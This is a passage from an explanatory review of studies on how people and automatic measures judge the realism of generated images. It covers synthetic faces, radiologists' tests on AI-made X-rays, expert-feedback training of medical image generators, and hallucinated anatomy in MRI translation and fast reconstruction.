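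Zhou and colleagues sampled the same trained StyleGAN with and without truncation, a setting that keeps the random inputs near the middle of their range and so yields more typical, less varied faces. Truncation raised the human score from 19.0% to 27.6%, but it also worsened the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, from 4.4 to 13.8. FID compares the statistics of two large sets of images, as an image-recognition network called Inception represents them, and a lower value means a closer match. By this measure, truncation made the generated images as a set less like the real photographs, even though they passed for real more often.

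That conclusion depends on FID being a good measure, and *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) gives reason to doubt that it is. The researchers collected 207,000 judgments from more than 1,000 paid participants on images from 41 generators, and compared them with 17 automatic measures. On the three more demanding of their four image collections, none of the common measures computed with Inception correlated strongly with human judgments. Diffusion models fooled people more often than every other kind of generator in three of the four collections, but FID often ranked GANs ahead of them. The researchers attributed much of the mismatch to Inception, which was trained to sort pictures into 1,000 categories and, given a portrait, responds mostly to things other than the face. When they replaced it with DINOv2, a network trained without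 category labels, the automatic ranking largely agreed with the human one.

Stein and colleagues go further and treat the rate at which people are fooled as the ground truth for realism. This is reasonable for a picture meant only to look real to people. But they confine the claim to realism and measure variety and copying separately, because their participants had no way to judge either. A diffusion model called DiT fooled people more often when the researchers set it to follow its category labels strictly, although its images within each category then varied less. The strict version ranked lower even on the DINOv2 measure, which generally agreed with people's judgments. The trade-off in the StyleGAN comparison therefore isn't just an artefact of Inception. Most of the generators trained on the simplest collection also reproduced some of its pictures almost pixel for pixel. Viewers can't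 mark these copies down for looking fake, because they are in effect real photographs.

### Faces that look more real than real ones

In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid asked people to tell faces made by StyleGAN2, StyleGAN's successor, from real photographs. According to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*, people could hardly tell them apart and rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) split the data by race because about 69% of StyleGAN2's training faces were White. They also ran a new experiment in which 124 White American adults each judged 50 generated and 50 real White faces. The table compares these results with those from HYPE.

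| Faces | Generated faces called real | Real faces called real |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, 1,024 pixels, without truncation (Zhou and colleagues) | 18.5% | 80.5% |
| StyleGAN, 1,024 pixels, with truncation (Zhou and colleagues) | 28.4% | 73.2% |
| StyleGAN, 64 pixels, with truncation (Zhou and colleagues) | 62.2% | 60.7% |
| StyleGAN2, non-White faces (Nightingale and Farid's data) | 50.5% | 51.3% |
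| StyleGAN2, White faces (Nightingale and Farid's data) | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| StyleGAN2, White faces (Miller and colleagues) | 65.9% | 51.1% |

The right-hand column shows that better fakes also make viewers doubt real photographs, because viewers can no longer find a reliable difference between the two.

For White faces, though, participants in the new experiment did worse than chance. They were right about 43% of the time, so reversing all their answers would have made them right about 57% of the time. They were responding to a real difference between generated and real faces, but they mistook which kind it indicated. Four of the five faces they most often called human were generated, and four of the five they most often called artificial were photographs of real people.

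Miller and colleagues explain this with face-space theory, which holds that the mind represents each face by how far it differs from an average one. Generators favour the most common features of their training data, so their faces lie closer to the average. In a second experiment, with 610 adults, the researchers identified attributes, such as proportions, familiarity and memorability, that distinguished generated faces from real ones but that participants had misinterpreted. People seem to have judged familiar-looking, unremarkable faces to be real, although such faces were more likely to be generated.

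Judged realism therefore can't be a measure of closeness to reality. Nothing is closer to the distribution of real photographs than real photographs, so any measure of closeness must give them the top score. The best discriminator in GAN theory does this. Its average verdict on real images exceeds its average verdict on generated ones by half the sum of (p_data − p_gen)² / (p_data + p_gen) over all images, which is never negative. In the glasses example, the averages are 0.53 and 0.47. Miller and colleagues' participants, however, judged generated faces to be real more often than real ones. If a developer had rewarded a generator with their verdicts, a perfect reproduction of the real photographs would have been approved 51% of the time, and a stream of smooth, average faces 66%. In the approval formula, with real photographs as the correct outputs, f is larger than s, so training would move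 the generator away from reproducing real photographs.

These findings may not generalise. The researchers used only generated faces without visible faults, as someone choosing a fake profile picture would, so the percentages don't apply to everything StyleGAN2 produces. The effect is absent for non-White faces, which were less common in the network's training data. Stein and colleagues also found that the rarity of a real image did not predict how often viewers mistook it for a fake. A preference for the typical may be specific to faces, because people have strong expectations of what a normal face looks like. *AI-generated food stimuli match real counterparts in perceived healthiness and calorie content* reviews earlier research that found generated dishes looked less real than photographed ones.

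StyleGAN2 is also an old generator by now. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, found that people could not tell generated pictures of familiar faces from photographs. This is a weaker result than that of Miller and colleagues, whose participants judged generated faces to be real more often than real ones. But one clear case like the Miller result is enough to show that images can look more real to people without being closer to reality.

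### What the judge had to go on

An output passes when a particular judge, given a certain amount of time to look, finds no difference it can correctly use to tell the output from a real one. Changing the viewing conditions can reverse the verdict on the same image. In a second version of HYPE, Zhou and colleagues flashed each image on the screen, covered it with patterned noise to wipe out the afterimage, and shortened the exposure when a worker answered correctly. Workers needed about 363 milliseconds to tell real faces from the truncated 1,024-pixel fakes, so the same fake could pass at 200 milliseconds and fail at 500.

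A different judge can also succeed using the same information the first one had. Miller and colleagues gave a machine-learning program the attributes that had misled their participants, and it sorted the faces with high accuracy. Participants who made more mistakes about the generated faces were more confident in their answers, so their confidence gave no warning of their errors. About half of the participants performed poorly and had little insight into how poorly they performed.

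Once judges can only guess which images are real, their verdicts can't show whether a generator is still improving. In *Generating Brain MRI with StyleGAN2-ADA*, experts told real brain scans from synthetic ones with about 50% accuracy, whether the generator had trained on few scans or many. By an automatic measure, though, the share of synthetic images that fell within the range of the real ones rose from 71.5% to 86.5% with more training scans.

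## Radiologists and pathologists as judges of synthetic images

Radiologists and pathologists interpret medical images for a living, so they ought to be harder to fool than crowd workers. Researchers measure this with visual Turing tests, in which people label images as real or generated. Published results range from no better than guessing to 97% detection. Much of that spread comes from how researchers chose the images, instructed the judges and counted the answers.

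### Three tests of radiologists

Mickael Tordjman and colleagues published the experiment with 17 radiologists and ChatGPT's X-rays in *Radiology* in March 2026. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, describes three phases. In the first, the radiologists assessed the quality of 154 X-rays and offered a diagnosis for each, without knowing that GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, had made 77 of them. Seven of the 17 noticed on their own that some images were AI-generated. News coverage reports this as 41%, which is a share of radiologists rather than images, so it isn't comparable with the accuracy figures that follow.

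Once the radiologists knew about the fakes, they averaged 75% (95% confidence interval 68% to 81%), with individual scores between 58% and 92%, according to RSNA. On a separate set of 55 real chest X-rays and 55 from RoentGen, they averaged 70%. RSNA's news item gives 62% to 78% as the range of scores on this second set, but the abstract gives those numbers as the confidence interval around the average, so individual radiologists may well have scored outside it.

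Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh tested 182 radiologists in an online survey. EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills* reports that each radiologist saw 30 X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI images, 10 of them real and 20 generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. The researchers had adapted this general-purpose image model with only 20 to 30 reference images for each kind of scan, nearly all of normal anatomy. The radiologists classified a median of 77.8% of the images correctly. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, they recognised 75.0% of the generated images and 83.4% of the real ones, and felt about equally confident in both cases.

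*Eyes Tell the Truth* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, stating in its summary that radiologists identified 96.6% of the generated images as fake. The researchers used RoentGen to generate a chest X-ray from each of a set of real patients' written reports. A radiologist who took no further part removed the obviously unrealistic images, and the researchers drew 30 at random from the rest. Sixteen radiologists viewed these and 30 real X-rays while a camera tracked their eyes. They first made diagnoses, unaware that any image was synthetic, and about ten days later sorted the same images into real and generated.

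That number comes from giving each radiologist one vote per image and scoring the outcome. Individually, the radiologists caught 74% of the generated images and accepted 86% of the real ones, close to the results of the Edinburgh survey. If 16 people each have a 74% chance of catching a fake, and their mistakes are independent, at least nine of them will catch it about 97% of the time. The vote therefore doesn't show that RoentGen's images were easy to spot, since individual radiologists missed about a quarter of them.

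A developer could use this effect by rewarding a generator for convincing a panel instead of one specialist. That would remove random errors, but the panel would always make the mistakes that most of its members share. The most convincing fake in the Edinburgh survey was a head CT that only 24% of the radiologists classified correctly, and 43% were correct about another fake head CT. A majority vote of all 182 radiologists would have accepted both as real.

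### Sensitivity and response bias

Two thirds of the images in the Edinburgh survey were generated, so a radiologist who answered "generated" every time would have scored 67%. The actual score of 77.8% is only 11 points higher. Half the images in Tordjman and colleagues' study were generated, so the same strategy would have scored 50% there. The study's 75% is therefore the more impressive result, although it is lower.

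The chest X-ray study by Wang and colleagues shows how misleading accuracy can be. It used 1,280 generated X-rays and 320 real ones, and the four radiologists did not know the proportion. They were right in 54.5% of their judgments, while answering "generated" every time would have scored 80%. Yet they could clearly distinguish real from generated images to some extent, because they accepted 92.4% of the real images as real and only 55% of the generated ones.

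Psychologists deal with this problem by separating two things that accuracy mixes. Suppose that every image gives the judge some impression of artificiality, that generated images give a stronger impression on average, and that the judge answers "generated" whenever the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions from real and generated images. Response bias is the position of the threshold. A cautious judge sets it high and misses many fakes, while a suspicious one sets it low and rejects many real images. (Medical papers often use "sensitivity" for the share of fakes caught, which depends on both.)

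If the impressions from each kind of image follow a bell curve of the same width, the two quantities are

sensitivity = z(share of generated images caught) + z(share of real images accepted),

bias = ½ × [z(share of real images accepted) − z(share of generated images caught)],

where z(q) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share q of the area below it. Zero sensitivity means guessing, and a positive bias means a leaning towards "real". The table applies these formulas to the published percentages. The results are approximate, because the percentages average over radiologists with different thresholds.

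| | Generated images caught | Real images accepted | Overall accuracy | Score for always answering "generated" | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cronshaw and Williams, 182 radiologists | 75.0% | 83.4% | 77.8% | 67% | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| Wong and colleagues, 16 radiologists | 74% | 86% | 80% | 50% | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, 4 radiologists | 45.0% | 92.4% | 54.5% | 80% | 1.3 | 0.8 |

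The four radiologists who caught 45% of the generated images were somewhat worse than the others at telling generated images from real ones, but they differed more in how reluctant they were to call an image generated. With the same ability and no bias toward answering "real", they would have caught about 74% of the generated images and accepted about 74% of the real ones. Their reluctance made sense given what they knew. Almost every X-ray in a hospital is real, and each image in the study came with an age, a sex and a specific finding, much as it would at work.

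Wang and colleagues also ran a test that largely removes response bias. They took the generated images that a radiologist had called real, at least those made by editing a real X-ray, and showed each one to the same radiologist beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologist had to pick the generated one. Overall, the radiologists chose correctly in 79% of cases for images from OpenAI's model and 84% for images from Google's, where guessing would give 50%. Individual results ranged from 61% to 98%. So most of the images they had called real contained visible signs of their origin, which the radiologists could use once they had a real X-ray for comparison and knew that one of the pair was fake.

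Bias matters for training because the reward depends on the judge's verdict, regardless of anything the judge half noticed. If we count generated images as the wrong outputs in the approval formula, these four radiologists had a false approval rate of 0.55, compared with 0.25 in the Edinburgh survey. Telling them that four in five images were fake might have lowered their rate considerably without teaching them anything about X-rays. It would also have led them to reject more real images.

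The proportion of fakes also affects how likely a verdict is to be correct. In Wang and colleagues' set, about 96% of the images that the radiologists called generated really were. If they applied the same threshold to an archive with one fake per hundred images, the figure would be about 6%, because the real images they wrongly called generated would far outnumber the fakes they caught.

### Generators, image types and small samples

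Some of the spread reflects real differences between images. In Wang and colleagues' study, radiologists detected 64% of the images that Google's model generated from text alone, but 30% of those that OpenAI's model made by editing a real X-ray of a healthy person. Editing leaves the patient's ribs, the exposure and the image noise mostly unchanged, so the model has less to get wrong. The radiologists also detected more of the images of a collapsed lung, which shows up as a very fine line, than of pneumonia (55% versus 39%).

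Resolution has a similar effect, as *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation* found with a GAN in 2021. Radiologists did no better than guessing on chest X-rays and brain scans 128 pixels wide, but they reached 71% on chest X-rays 512 pixels wide. A larger image has more detail for the judge to inspect and more places where the generator can make a mistake. In the Edinburgh survey, radiologists scored higher on X-rays (91%) and ultrasound (88%) than on MRI (77%) and CT (70%). However, each figure comes from a handful of images, and AuntMinnie reports that the differences were not statistically significant.

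Years of experience made no measurable difference in either Tordjman and colleagues' study or the Edinburgh survey. Relevant specialisation helped a little in the Edinburgh survey, where radiologists classified 80.7% of images correctly within their own specialty and 76.9% outside it.

A small study can't show that synthetic images are as good as real ones, even if experts do no better than guessing. Readers often draw that conclusion from several older studies with this result. Suppose a radiologist can sort 60% of images correctly and judges 50 images. About two times in three, a standard one-sided test will fail to distinguish this ability from guessing. In the study by Myong and colleagues, five radiologists each judged 55 images from a GAN and caught 53.5% of them. That result is compatible with a true rate between about 48% and 59%, even before allowing for differences between the radiologists.

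To show that real and generated images are equivalent for a group of judges, researchers have to set a range for the judges' accuracy in advance, such as 45% to 55%, and collect enough judgments for the whole confidence interval to fall inside it. That takes about 400 independent judgments if their true accuracy is exactly 50%, and more if it is slightly off or if the judges differ in ability. Even then, the result may not last. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, nine cardiologists who had never heard of GANs did no better than guessing on generated maps of blood flow in the heart, but their average accuracy rose by about 20% on a second attempt.

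### What gives a fake away

Tordjman said the fakes in his study looked "too perfect", with overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines, symmetrical lungs and very uniform blood vessels. Fractures were unusually clean and often ran through only one side of the bone. Wong and colleagues found that RoentGen had the most trouble with bones, medical devices and fine details of the lungs and vessels. Apart from the fractures, few of these signs have much to do with the disease the image is supposed to show.

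An image can therefore be recognisable as fake and still depict a disease correctly. In the diagnosis phase of Wong and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists' findings agreed with the original report for 59% of the generated X-rays and 55% of the real ones, a difference that chance could explain. The radiologists then recognised most of the same generated X-rays as fake.

A reward for passing as real would therefore push a generator to draw rougher bones and more curved spines. This would make the anatomy more realistic but do little to ensure that an image labelled "pneumonia" shows pneumonia. A developer who needs the images to match their labels has to ask the specialists a different question.

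### A pathologist's flags as a reward

In a four-step process, Sun and colleagues asked a pathologist to judge whether each image was a plausible example of a stated type of bone marrow cell. The pathologist knew that every image was synthetic.

1. They trained a diffusion model on 128 real images of each of 16 cell types. The images were only 64 pixels wide and each showed a single cell.
2. The model produced 3,936 synthetic cells, and the pathologist checked each against seven criteria: cell size, the shape and size of the nucleus, the ratio of nucleus to surrounding cytoplasm, the cytoplasm's colour and consistency, the pattern of the chromatin (the material inside the nucleus), inclusions, and granules. One violation was enough to flag the image as implausible. To save time, the pathologist did not record which criterion it had failed.
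3. They trained a reward model to predict the flag from the image and its declared cell type, adding the real images with shuffled labels.
4. They trained the diffusion model further, on its own synthetic images and on real ones together. Each synthetic image counted in proportion to its predicted plausibility, so the model learned most from those that the pathologist would probably accept. The real images kept it from drifting away from the original data.

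An expert then judged 400 images from the model before this last step and 400 from after it. The share judged plausible rose from 21% to 75%. It rose for every cell type, from 16% to 100% for basophils, a rare kind of white blood cell, but only from 12% to 40% for monocytes, a common kind.

On its own, this rise shows that the model learned to satisfy the criteria as a pathologist applies them. Sun and colleagues make the same point, noting that the evaluator here fills the role of the reward model. Approval would rise if the cells were better or if the errors were harder to see. The pathologist's verdicts also varied between sessions. When the pathologist first reviewed the untuned model's images to produce the flags, 38% passed, but only 21% of images from the same model passed in the later test. The pathologist had evidently become stricter, perhaps because the later batch included better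 images for comparison. Such a shift is too small to explain a 54-point rise within one test, but it could easily produce or hide a smaller gain.

The better evidence comes from a downstream task, the use the images are made for. Sun and colleagues trained programs to recognise the 16 cell types using only synthetic images, then tested them on real cells whose types specialists had agreed on. They scored each program out of 100 using F1, which combines the share of a type's cells that the program finds with the share of its identifications that are right.

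| Training images for the cell classifier | F1 on real cells |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, no feedback | 60.3 |
| Synthetic, automatic feedback from a cell-type classifier | 63.5 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's flags only | 71.8 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's flags plus real images with shuffled labels | 75.8 |
| Real | 79.0 |

The full method closed more than four fifths of the gap between untuned synthetic images and real ones. A generator that had only learned to hide its mistakes from the pathologist would not be expected to produce this gain, because a program that learns from subtly wrong basophils will do badly on real ones. About a quarter of the gain came from the shuffled labels, which involve no approval because the correct cell type of each real image was already known, and the rest came from the flags. Accuracy also rose steadily as the researchers used more of the flags, so extra training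 alone is unlikely to explain the result.

Variety also improved, although nobody had asked the pathologist to judge it. By one automatic measure, the share of real images within the generator's range rose from 52% to 57% with the pathologist's feedback, but fell to 44% with automatic feedback.

Several aspects of this task made it well suited to rewarding expert approval. The untuned model made obvious mistakes in most of its images, so there was much to correct. The criteria described the features that distinguish cell types, which a classifier also needs. And a 64-pixel image of a single cell has little detail in which an error could go unnoticed.

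### Clinicians' scores for whole scans

MINIM, a model that generates several kinds of medical image from text, is a larger attempt to use experts' ratings. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Self-improving generative foundation model for synthetic medical image generation and clinical applications*, published in *Nature Medicine*. The team explains in *Generating synthetic medical data improves clinical applications* that clinicians score the images from 1 to 3 for quality and for how well they match the text, and that these scores serve as the reward for further training.

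Adding MINIM's images to real ones improved performance by an average of 12% on eye-related tasks, 15% on chest, 13% on brain and 17% on breast tasks. The team calls its use of human feedback effective, but these averages measure the benefit of the synthetic images as a whole, not how much the clinicians' scores contributed.

Some of MINIM's uses also depend on features that clinicians can't reliably score. The team used it to help predict from lung CT scans whether a tumour carries a mutation in the EGFR gene, which determines whether certain drugs will work. Doctors normally learn this from a laboratory test of the tumour. A clinician can judge whether a generated scan looks like a scan of a lung tumour, but can't reliably tell whether it looks like one with an EGFR mutation, so the score can't reward the generator for getting that right.

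*Evaluating and Improving the Effectiveness of Synthetic Chest X-Rays*, by Prakash, Valanarasu and colleagues at Stanford, compares images from before and after training on experts' scores and finds that the training did not help. The team extended the image generator RoentGen to accept an outline of an organ or a disease as well as text. Four radiologists scored about 200 sets of four images, from 0 for low quality to 5 for high, and the team then trained the generator on these preferences for another 4,000 steps.

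They used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which does without a reward model. It takes two images for the same prompt and adjusts the generator to reduce

−log σ( β × [log(p_new(better) / p_old(better)) − log(p_new(worse) / p_old(worse))] ).

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the original and adjusted generators, respectively, assign to an image. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. The expression shrinks when the adjustment raises the probability of the higher-scoring image relative to that of the other.

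To test the result, the researchers trained pneumonia detectors on a tenth of a public collection of real X-rays, with or without synthetic images added. Real images alone gave an F1 score of 0.110, where 1 is perfect. Adding images from the untuned generator raised the score to 0.146, but adding images from the generator tuned to radiologists' preferences raised it only to 0.118, so the tuning had removed most of the benefit of the synthetic images.

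The experiment is too weak to show that the radiologists rewarded good looks at the expense of content, because chance could account for the whole reversal. Each figure is an average of only two trials. The score for the same tenth of the real images is 0.110 in this experiment but 0.095 elsewhere in the paper, a discrepancy about half as large as the gap between the tuned and untuned generators. All three programs also performed poorly compared with the 0.326 produced by the full set of real images.

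If the effect is real, lost variety is a plausible cause. Radiologists who prefer clear, typical images will teach a generator to make them, and a program that learns from those images may miss faint or unusual pneumonia. Another experiment in the paper is consistent with this. The researchers used an AI model to select the synthetic images that best matched their disease labels, and a program for five chest conditions then scored 0.258 with the selected images and 0.289 with unselected ones. Prakash and colleagues take this as a sign that volume and variety matter more than the quality of each image. But selection also reduces the number of images, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from lost variety.

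The extra training could also have done damage regardless of what the radiologists preferred. It repeated about 200 sets of images many times over 4,000 steps, and Prakash and colleagues warn that methods like DPO can fit a small set of preferences too closely. More training isn't always harmful, though, since 9,000 steps on images that the AI model had selected left the score practically unchanged, at 0.290. The missing comparison is a generator given the same 4,000 steps of DPO with the radiologists' scores scrambled. If it did just as badly, that would point to the procedure as the cause, and if it did better, to the preferences.

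Prakash and colleagues blame the small number of radiologists, but the question they asked the radiologists may have mattered as much. Sun and colleagues' pathologist checked specific features of a stated cell type in almost 4,000 images. The Stanford radiologists gave a general score to about 800 images. The prompts for those images came from whatever the source reports mentioned, so many of the radiologists' preferences had nothing to do with pneumonia.

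### AI models that apply experts' criteria

Applying detailed criteria by hand takes a lot of work, so some researchers have specialists write them and an AI model check them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Doctor Approved* for photographs of 20 skin conditions. A dermatologist wrote a checklist for each condition, covering location, type of lesion, shape or size, colour, and texture. The lupus checklist, for instance, includes a symmetric butterfly-shaped rash across the cheeks. The generator edits a real photograph of one condition to show another, producing two versions. GPT-4o then marks which of the five criteria each version meets, and the version that meets more becomes the preferred one. The researchers used 1,024 such pairs.

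They added the resulting images to 3,100 real photographs and trained a program to recognise the 20 conditions. With real photographs alone, the program was right 29.3% of the time. Adding images from the generator before it received any feedback raised this to 31.5%, and adding images made after DPO raised it to 38.3%. When the dermatologist's checklist for each condition was a single sentence, the figure was 32.8%, so the detail in the criteria accounted for much of the improvement. Medical experts checked 200 images per method and found that the share meeting at least three of the five criteria had risen from 18.5% to 55.5%.

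The last result has the same weakness as the rise in Sun and colleagues' approval rate, because the experts used the criteria that the training had rewarded. GPT-4o's reliability is also uncertain. The researchers had it describe 100 real photographs according to the five criteria, and a dermatologist gave about 86% of the descriptions at least three points out of five. That is reassuring for ordinary photographs, but a generator trained on GPT-4o's judgments may learn to produce images that GPT-4o misjudges. The recognition test is the stronger evidence because it used real photographs, on which the ability to satisfy GPT-4o gives no advantage.

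Chung, El Darzi and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, go a step further and have AI models write the checklists as well. Nobody rates any image during training. Another AI model, trained to relate medical images to text, computes a reward with four equal parts:

- how well the image matches a detailed description of a particular real image
- how well it matches the checklist for its disease
- how confidently a classifier trained on real, labelled images assigns it to the right disease
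- how closely it resembles the real image behind the description.

Only the checklist and the description resemble an expert's approval. The classifier and the real image add information about what patients with the disease look like, as the shuffled labels did for Sun and colleagues. To reduce the risk of rewarding the quirks of one AI model, the researchers evaluated the finished generator with models other than the one that supplied the reward, and it still scored higher than the alternatives.

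Chung and colleagues then trained classifiers on a mix of real and synthetic images in four fields. The table compares their results with those of the other studies that report scores before and after feedback. The scales differ between rows, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| | Images | What the training rewarded | Classifier score before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
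| Sun and colleagues | Bone marrow cells | One pathologist's flags on seven criteria, and known labels | 60.3 | 75.8 |
| Prakash and colleagues | Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | Four radiologists' quality scores | 0.146 | 0.118 |
| *Doctor Approved* | Skin photographs | GPT-4o's marks on dermatologists' checklists | 31.5% | 38.3% |
| Chung and colleagues | Breast tissue under the microscope | AI-written criteria, known labels and real images | 79.5% | 83.8% |
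| Chung and colleagues | Retinas | The same | 79.1% | 80.1% |
| Chung and colleagues | Skin photographs | The same | 65.6% | 66.4% |
| Chung and colleagues | Chest X-rays | The same | 56.6% | 57.0% |

The large gains are for cells, tissue and, in one of two studies, skin. For chest X-rays, a diagnostic program that learned from Chung and colleagues' synthetic images gave only about two more correct answers on a test set of 495 images. Yet their evidence of expert approval is for these X-rays, which physicians clearly preferred to the alternatives. Two physicians ranked synthetic images from the competing methods in 100 cases, without knowing which method had made which, and put CRAFT's first 67% of the time.

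That doesn't prove the physicians were wrong, because a classifier's score is an imperfect test of correctness too. The classifier might already have learned all it could from the real X-rays, and then even flawless synthetic ones would hardly help. Conversely, Chung and colleagues point out that synthetic images can improve a classifier while still containing artefacts. A faulty image may help because it adds an example of a rare disease, and the classifier may never use the part that is wrong.

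## Realistic images that are false of the patient

A synthetic X-ray made to train a classifier doesn't depict a real person, so a small fault in it may do no harm. Image translation and image reconstruction, however, have to produce a picture of a particular patient. Translation converts one type of scan into another, such as an MRI into a CT that the patient never had. Reconstruction builds a picture from a scanner's raw measurements, often using fewer than usual to shorten the scan or reduce the radiation dose. Both can produce an image that looks exactly like a real scan but shows a tumour the patient doesn't have.

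Reconstructed scans, unlike synthetic X-rays, have a ground truth, at least in experiments. Researchers can take a full scan, discard part of the data, and compare the program's picture with the full version. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026), a paper on diffusion models that reconstruct images, distinguishes invented content that shows up as a fault in the picture from invented content that looks reasonable but contradicts the true image. A specialist who sees only the output can't catch the second kind. Checking the picture against the raw measurements can't rule it out either, because many different pictures can fit incomplete measurements.

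### Tumours that a translator adds or removes

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018), Cohen, Luck and Honari translated between FLAIR and T1 brain MRIs, which show the same tissue with different contrast. One of their methods, CycleGAN, learns from a set of FLAIR images and a set of T1 images that need not come from the same patients. A discriminator compares the translated images with the real T1 images. A second network translates each result back to FLAIR, and training penalises any difference from the original so that the translator can't ignore its input.

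The discriminator pushes the translated images towards the same mix of content as the T1 set. This helped when the task was to generate faces with the right share of glasses, but here it can cause serious errors. Suppose that half of the patients have a tumour, while 80% of the T1 images show one. To match the T1 set perfectly, the translator has to add tumours to the images of at least 30 of every 100 patients, all of them healthy. Requiring that the translated image can be turned back into the original doesn't prevent this, because the translator can hide the information needed to restore the original in the translated image. Even if the proportions were equal, a translator could turn every healthy brain into a sick one and vice versa, and it would satisfy both requirements if a second network reversed the swap.

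Cohen, Luck and Honari started from 1,700 synthetic MRI slices, half with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They varied the share of tumour images in the T1 training set from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and trained three kinds of translator at each step, 33 in all. In place of a doctor, a separate classifier that was right about 80% of the time labelled each translated test image as healthy or not.

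With CycleGAN, the share of test images labelled as having a tumour rose with the share of tumour images in the T1 training set. The model removed tumours when all the T1 training images were healthy and added them to healthy brains when all of them showed tumours. In the examples between these extremes, a tumour gradually appears and grows as the training share rises, although the patient's scan stays the same.

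The second translator used a discriminator that receives the patient's original image alongside the translation and can therefore check whether the two belong together. Its labels were more stable, but the difference between its images and the true T1 images still changed with the training mix. The third had no discriminator and minimised the average pixel-by-pixel difference from the true T1 image. It showed the least bias. It clearly failed when the training set contained no tumours, because it had never learned what a tumour looks like in T1. Trained only on tumour slices, it could still translate healthy brains, probably because every such slice also contains healthy tissue.

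The comparison somewhat favours the second and third translators. Both learned from matched pairs of images, so the share of tumours was the same on both sides, and only CycleGAN trained on mismatched sets. Cohen, Luck and Honari also call their demonstration a caricature, and few developers would train on a set made up entirely of tumours. But developers can only balance conditions that somebody has labelled, and a hospital's CT collection may contain too many or too few cases of an unlabelled one. The researchers advise against showing such translations to doctors for diagnosis, though they don't object to using them as extra training data for other programs.

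Automatic measures of realism don't reliably detect the problem. In *Rethinking Perceptual Metrics for Medical Image Translation*, Konz, Chen and colleagues (2024) translated MRI scans of the lower spine into CT and had a program trained on real CT scans find the bones in the results. They then measured how well these bones overlapped with those in the original scan, where 1 is a perfect match. The translator with the best FID, the measure that compares sets of images, scored 0.14, while another with a clearly worse FID scored 0.94. The second translator had the advantage of building its image from an outline of the patient's bones, and FID is unreliable for sets this small. Still, a developer choosing by FID would have picked a translator whose images mostly didn't let the program find the bones in the right place.

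### Missing and invented anatomy in faster MRI scans

An MRI scanner records a series of measurements called lines, which together describe the image as a sum of wave patterns, and a computer turns them into a picture. The scanner acquires lines at a fixed rate, so skipping three quarters of them makes the scan about four times as fast. Neural networks make up for the missing lines by learning what complete scans usually look like. The fastMRI challenges, organised by Facebook AI Research and New York University, compared such networks. The organisers deleted lines from complete scans and kept the complete versions as ground truth.

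*Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2019 challenge, which used knee scans. The organisers first selected the best entries by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity to the complete scan. Seven radiologists then ranked the four finalists in each category by overall image quality, with the complete scans available for reference. In one case at fourfold acceleration, the complete scan showed a small bony spur under the cartilage, but none of the four finalists' images did. At eightfold acceleration, a torn meniscus was hard to see in every finalist's image.

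A ranking can't penalise an error that all the candidates share. All four pictures lacked the spur, and one of them still had to come first. Knoll and colleagues acknowledge that the radiologists rated image quality subjectively, and that nobody tested whether the fast scans would lead to the same diagnoses as the complete ones.

They also point out that any method, with or without a neural network, might have lost the spur at that speed. A follow-up, *Evaluation of the robustness of learned MR image reconstruction to systematic deviations*, partly supports them. Johnson, Jeong and colleagues reran the finalists' networks on both cases at the same acceleration but with a different random choice of lines. The spur and the tear became more visible, so the original choice of lines was part of the cause. But the researchers also painted small squares and grids, objects absent from the training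 data, into the scans. Every network blurred them, and at eightfold acceleration the grids almost disappeared. The pictures otherwise looked good, so a reader without the complete scan would have had little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

For the 2020 challenge, the organisers switched to brain scans and asked radiologists a new question: how well did each image depict the disease? *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) reports that six radiologists ranked three finalists in each category, again with the complete scan as reference. They ranked images from 18 cases, six each for fourfold acceleration, eightfold acceleration, and fourfold acceleration on other manufacturers' scanners.

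The radiologists, who had this question and the reference to work from, noticed invented anatomy. One network drew a blood vessel that didn't exist, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid, and a third added a false groove or vessel on the brain's surface. In other cases, a network turned an abnormality into something normal, such as a groove or a vessel. This last error is especially dangerous when someone reads the image without the complete scan, because it removes the reason to look more closely.

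### What agreement with a similarity score can show

In 16 of the 18 cases, the radiologists gave their best rating to the picture with the highest SSIM among the three finalists. Chance alone would produce about six such matches. This is good evidence that radiologists who can see the true image prefer the picture closer to it, at least when the difference is large enough.

However, the 18 cases are not independent tests. One team, AIRS Medical, had the highest average SSIM and the best average rank from the radiologists in all three categories, so the result mostly reflects one team coming first by both measures. In the fourfold and eightfold categories, the radiologists placed the second and third teams in the opposite order from SSIM, though the scores were very close. The organisers had also used SSIM to choose the finalists, so the radiologists never saw an image that scored poorly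 on SSIM but depicted the disease well.

The best of three images may still not be good. Several radiologists commented that none of the eightfold images, and none from the other manufacturers' scanners, would be acceptable in practice. Yet the winning team's average SSIM was 0.952 at eightfold acceleration, only slightly below its 0.964 at fourfold.

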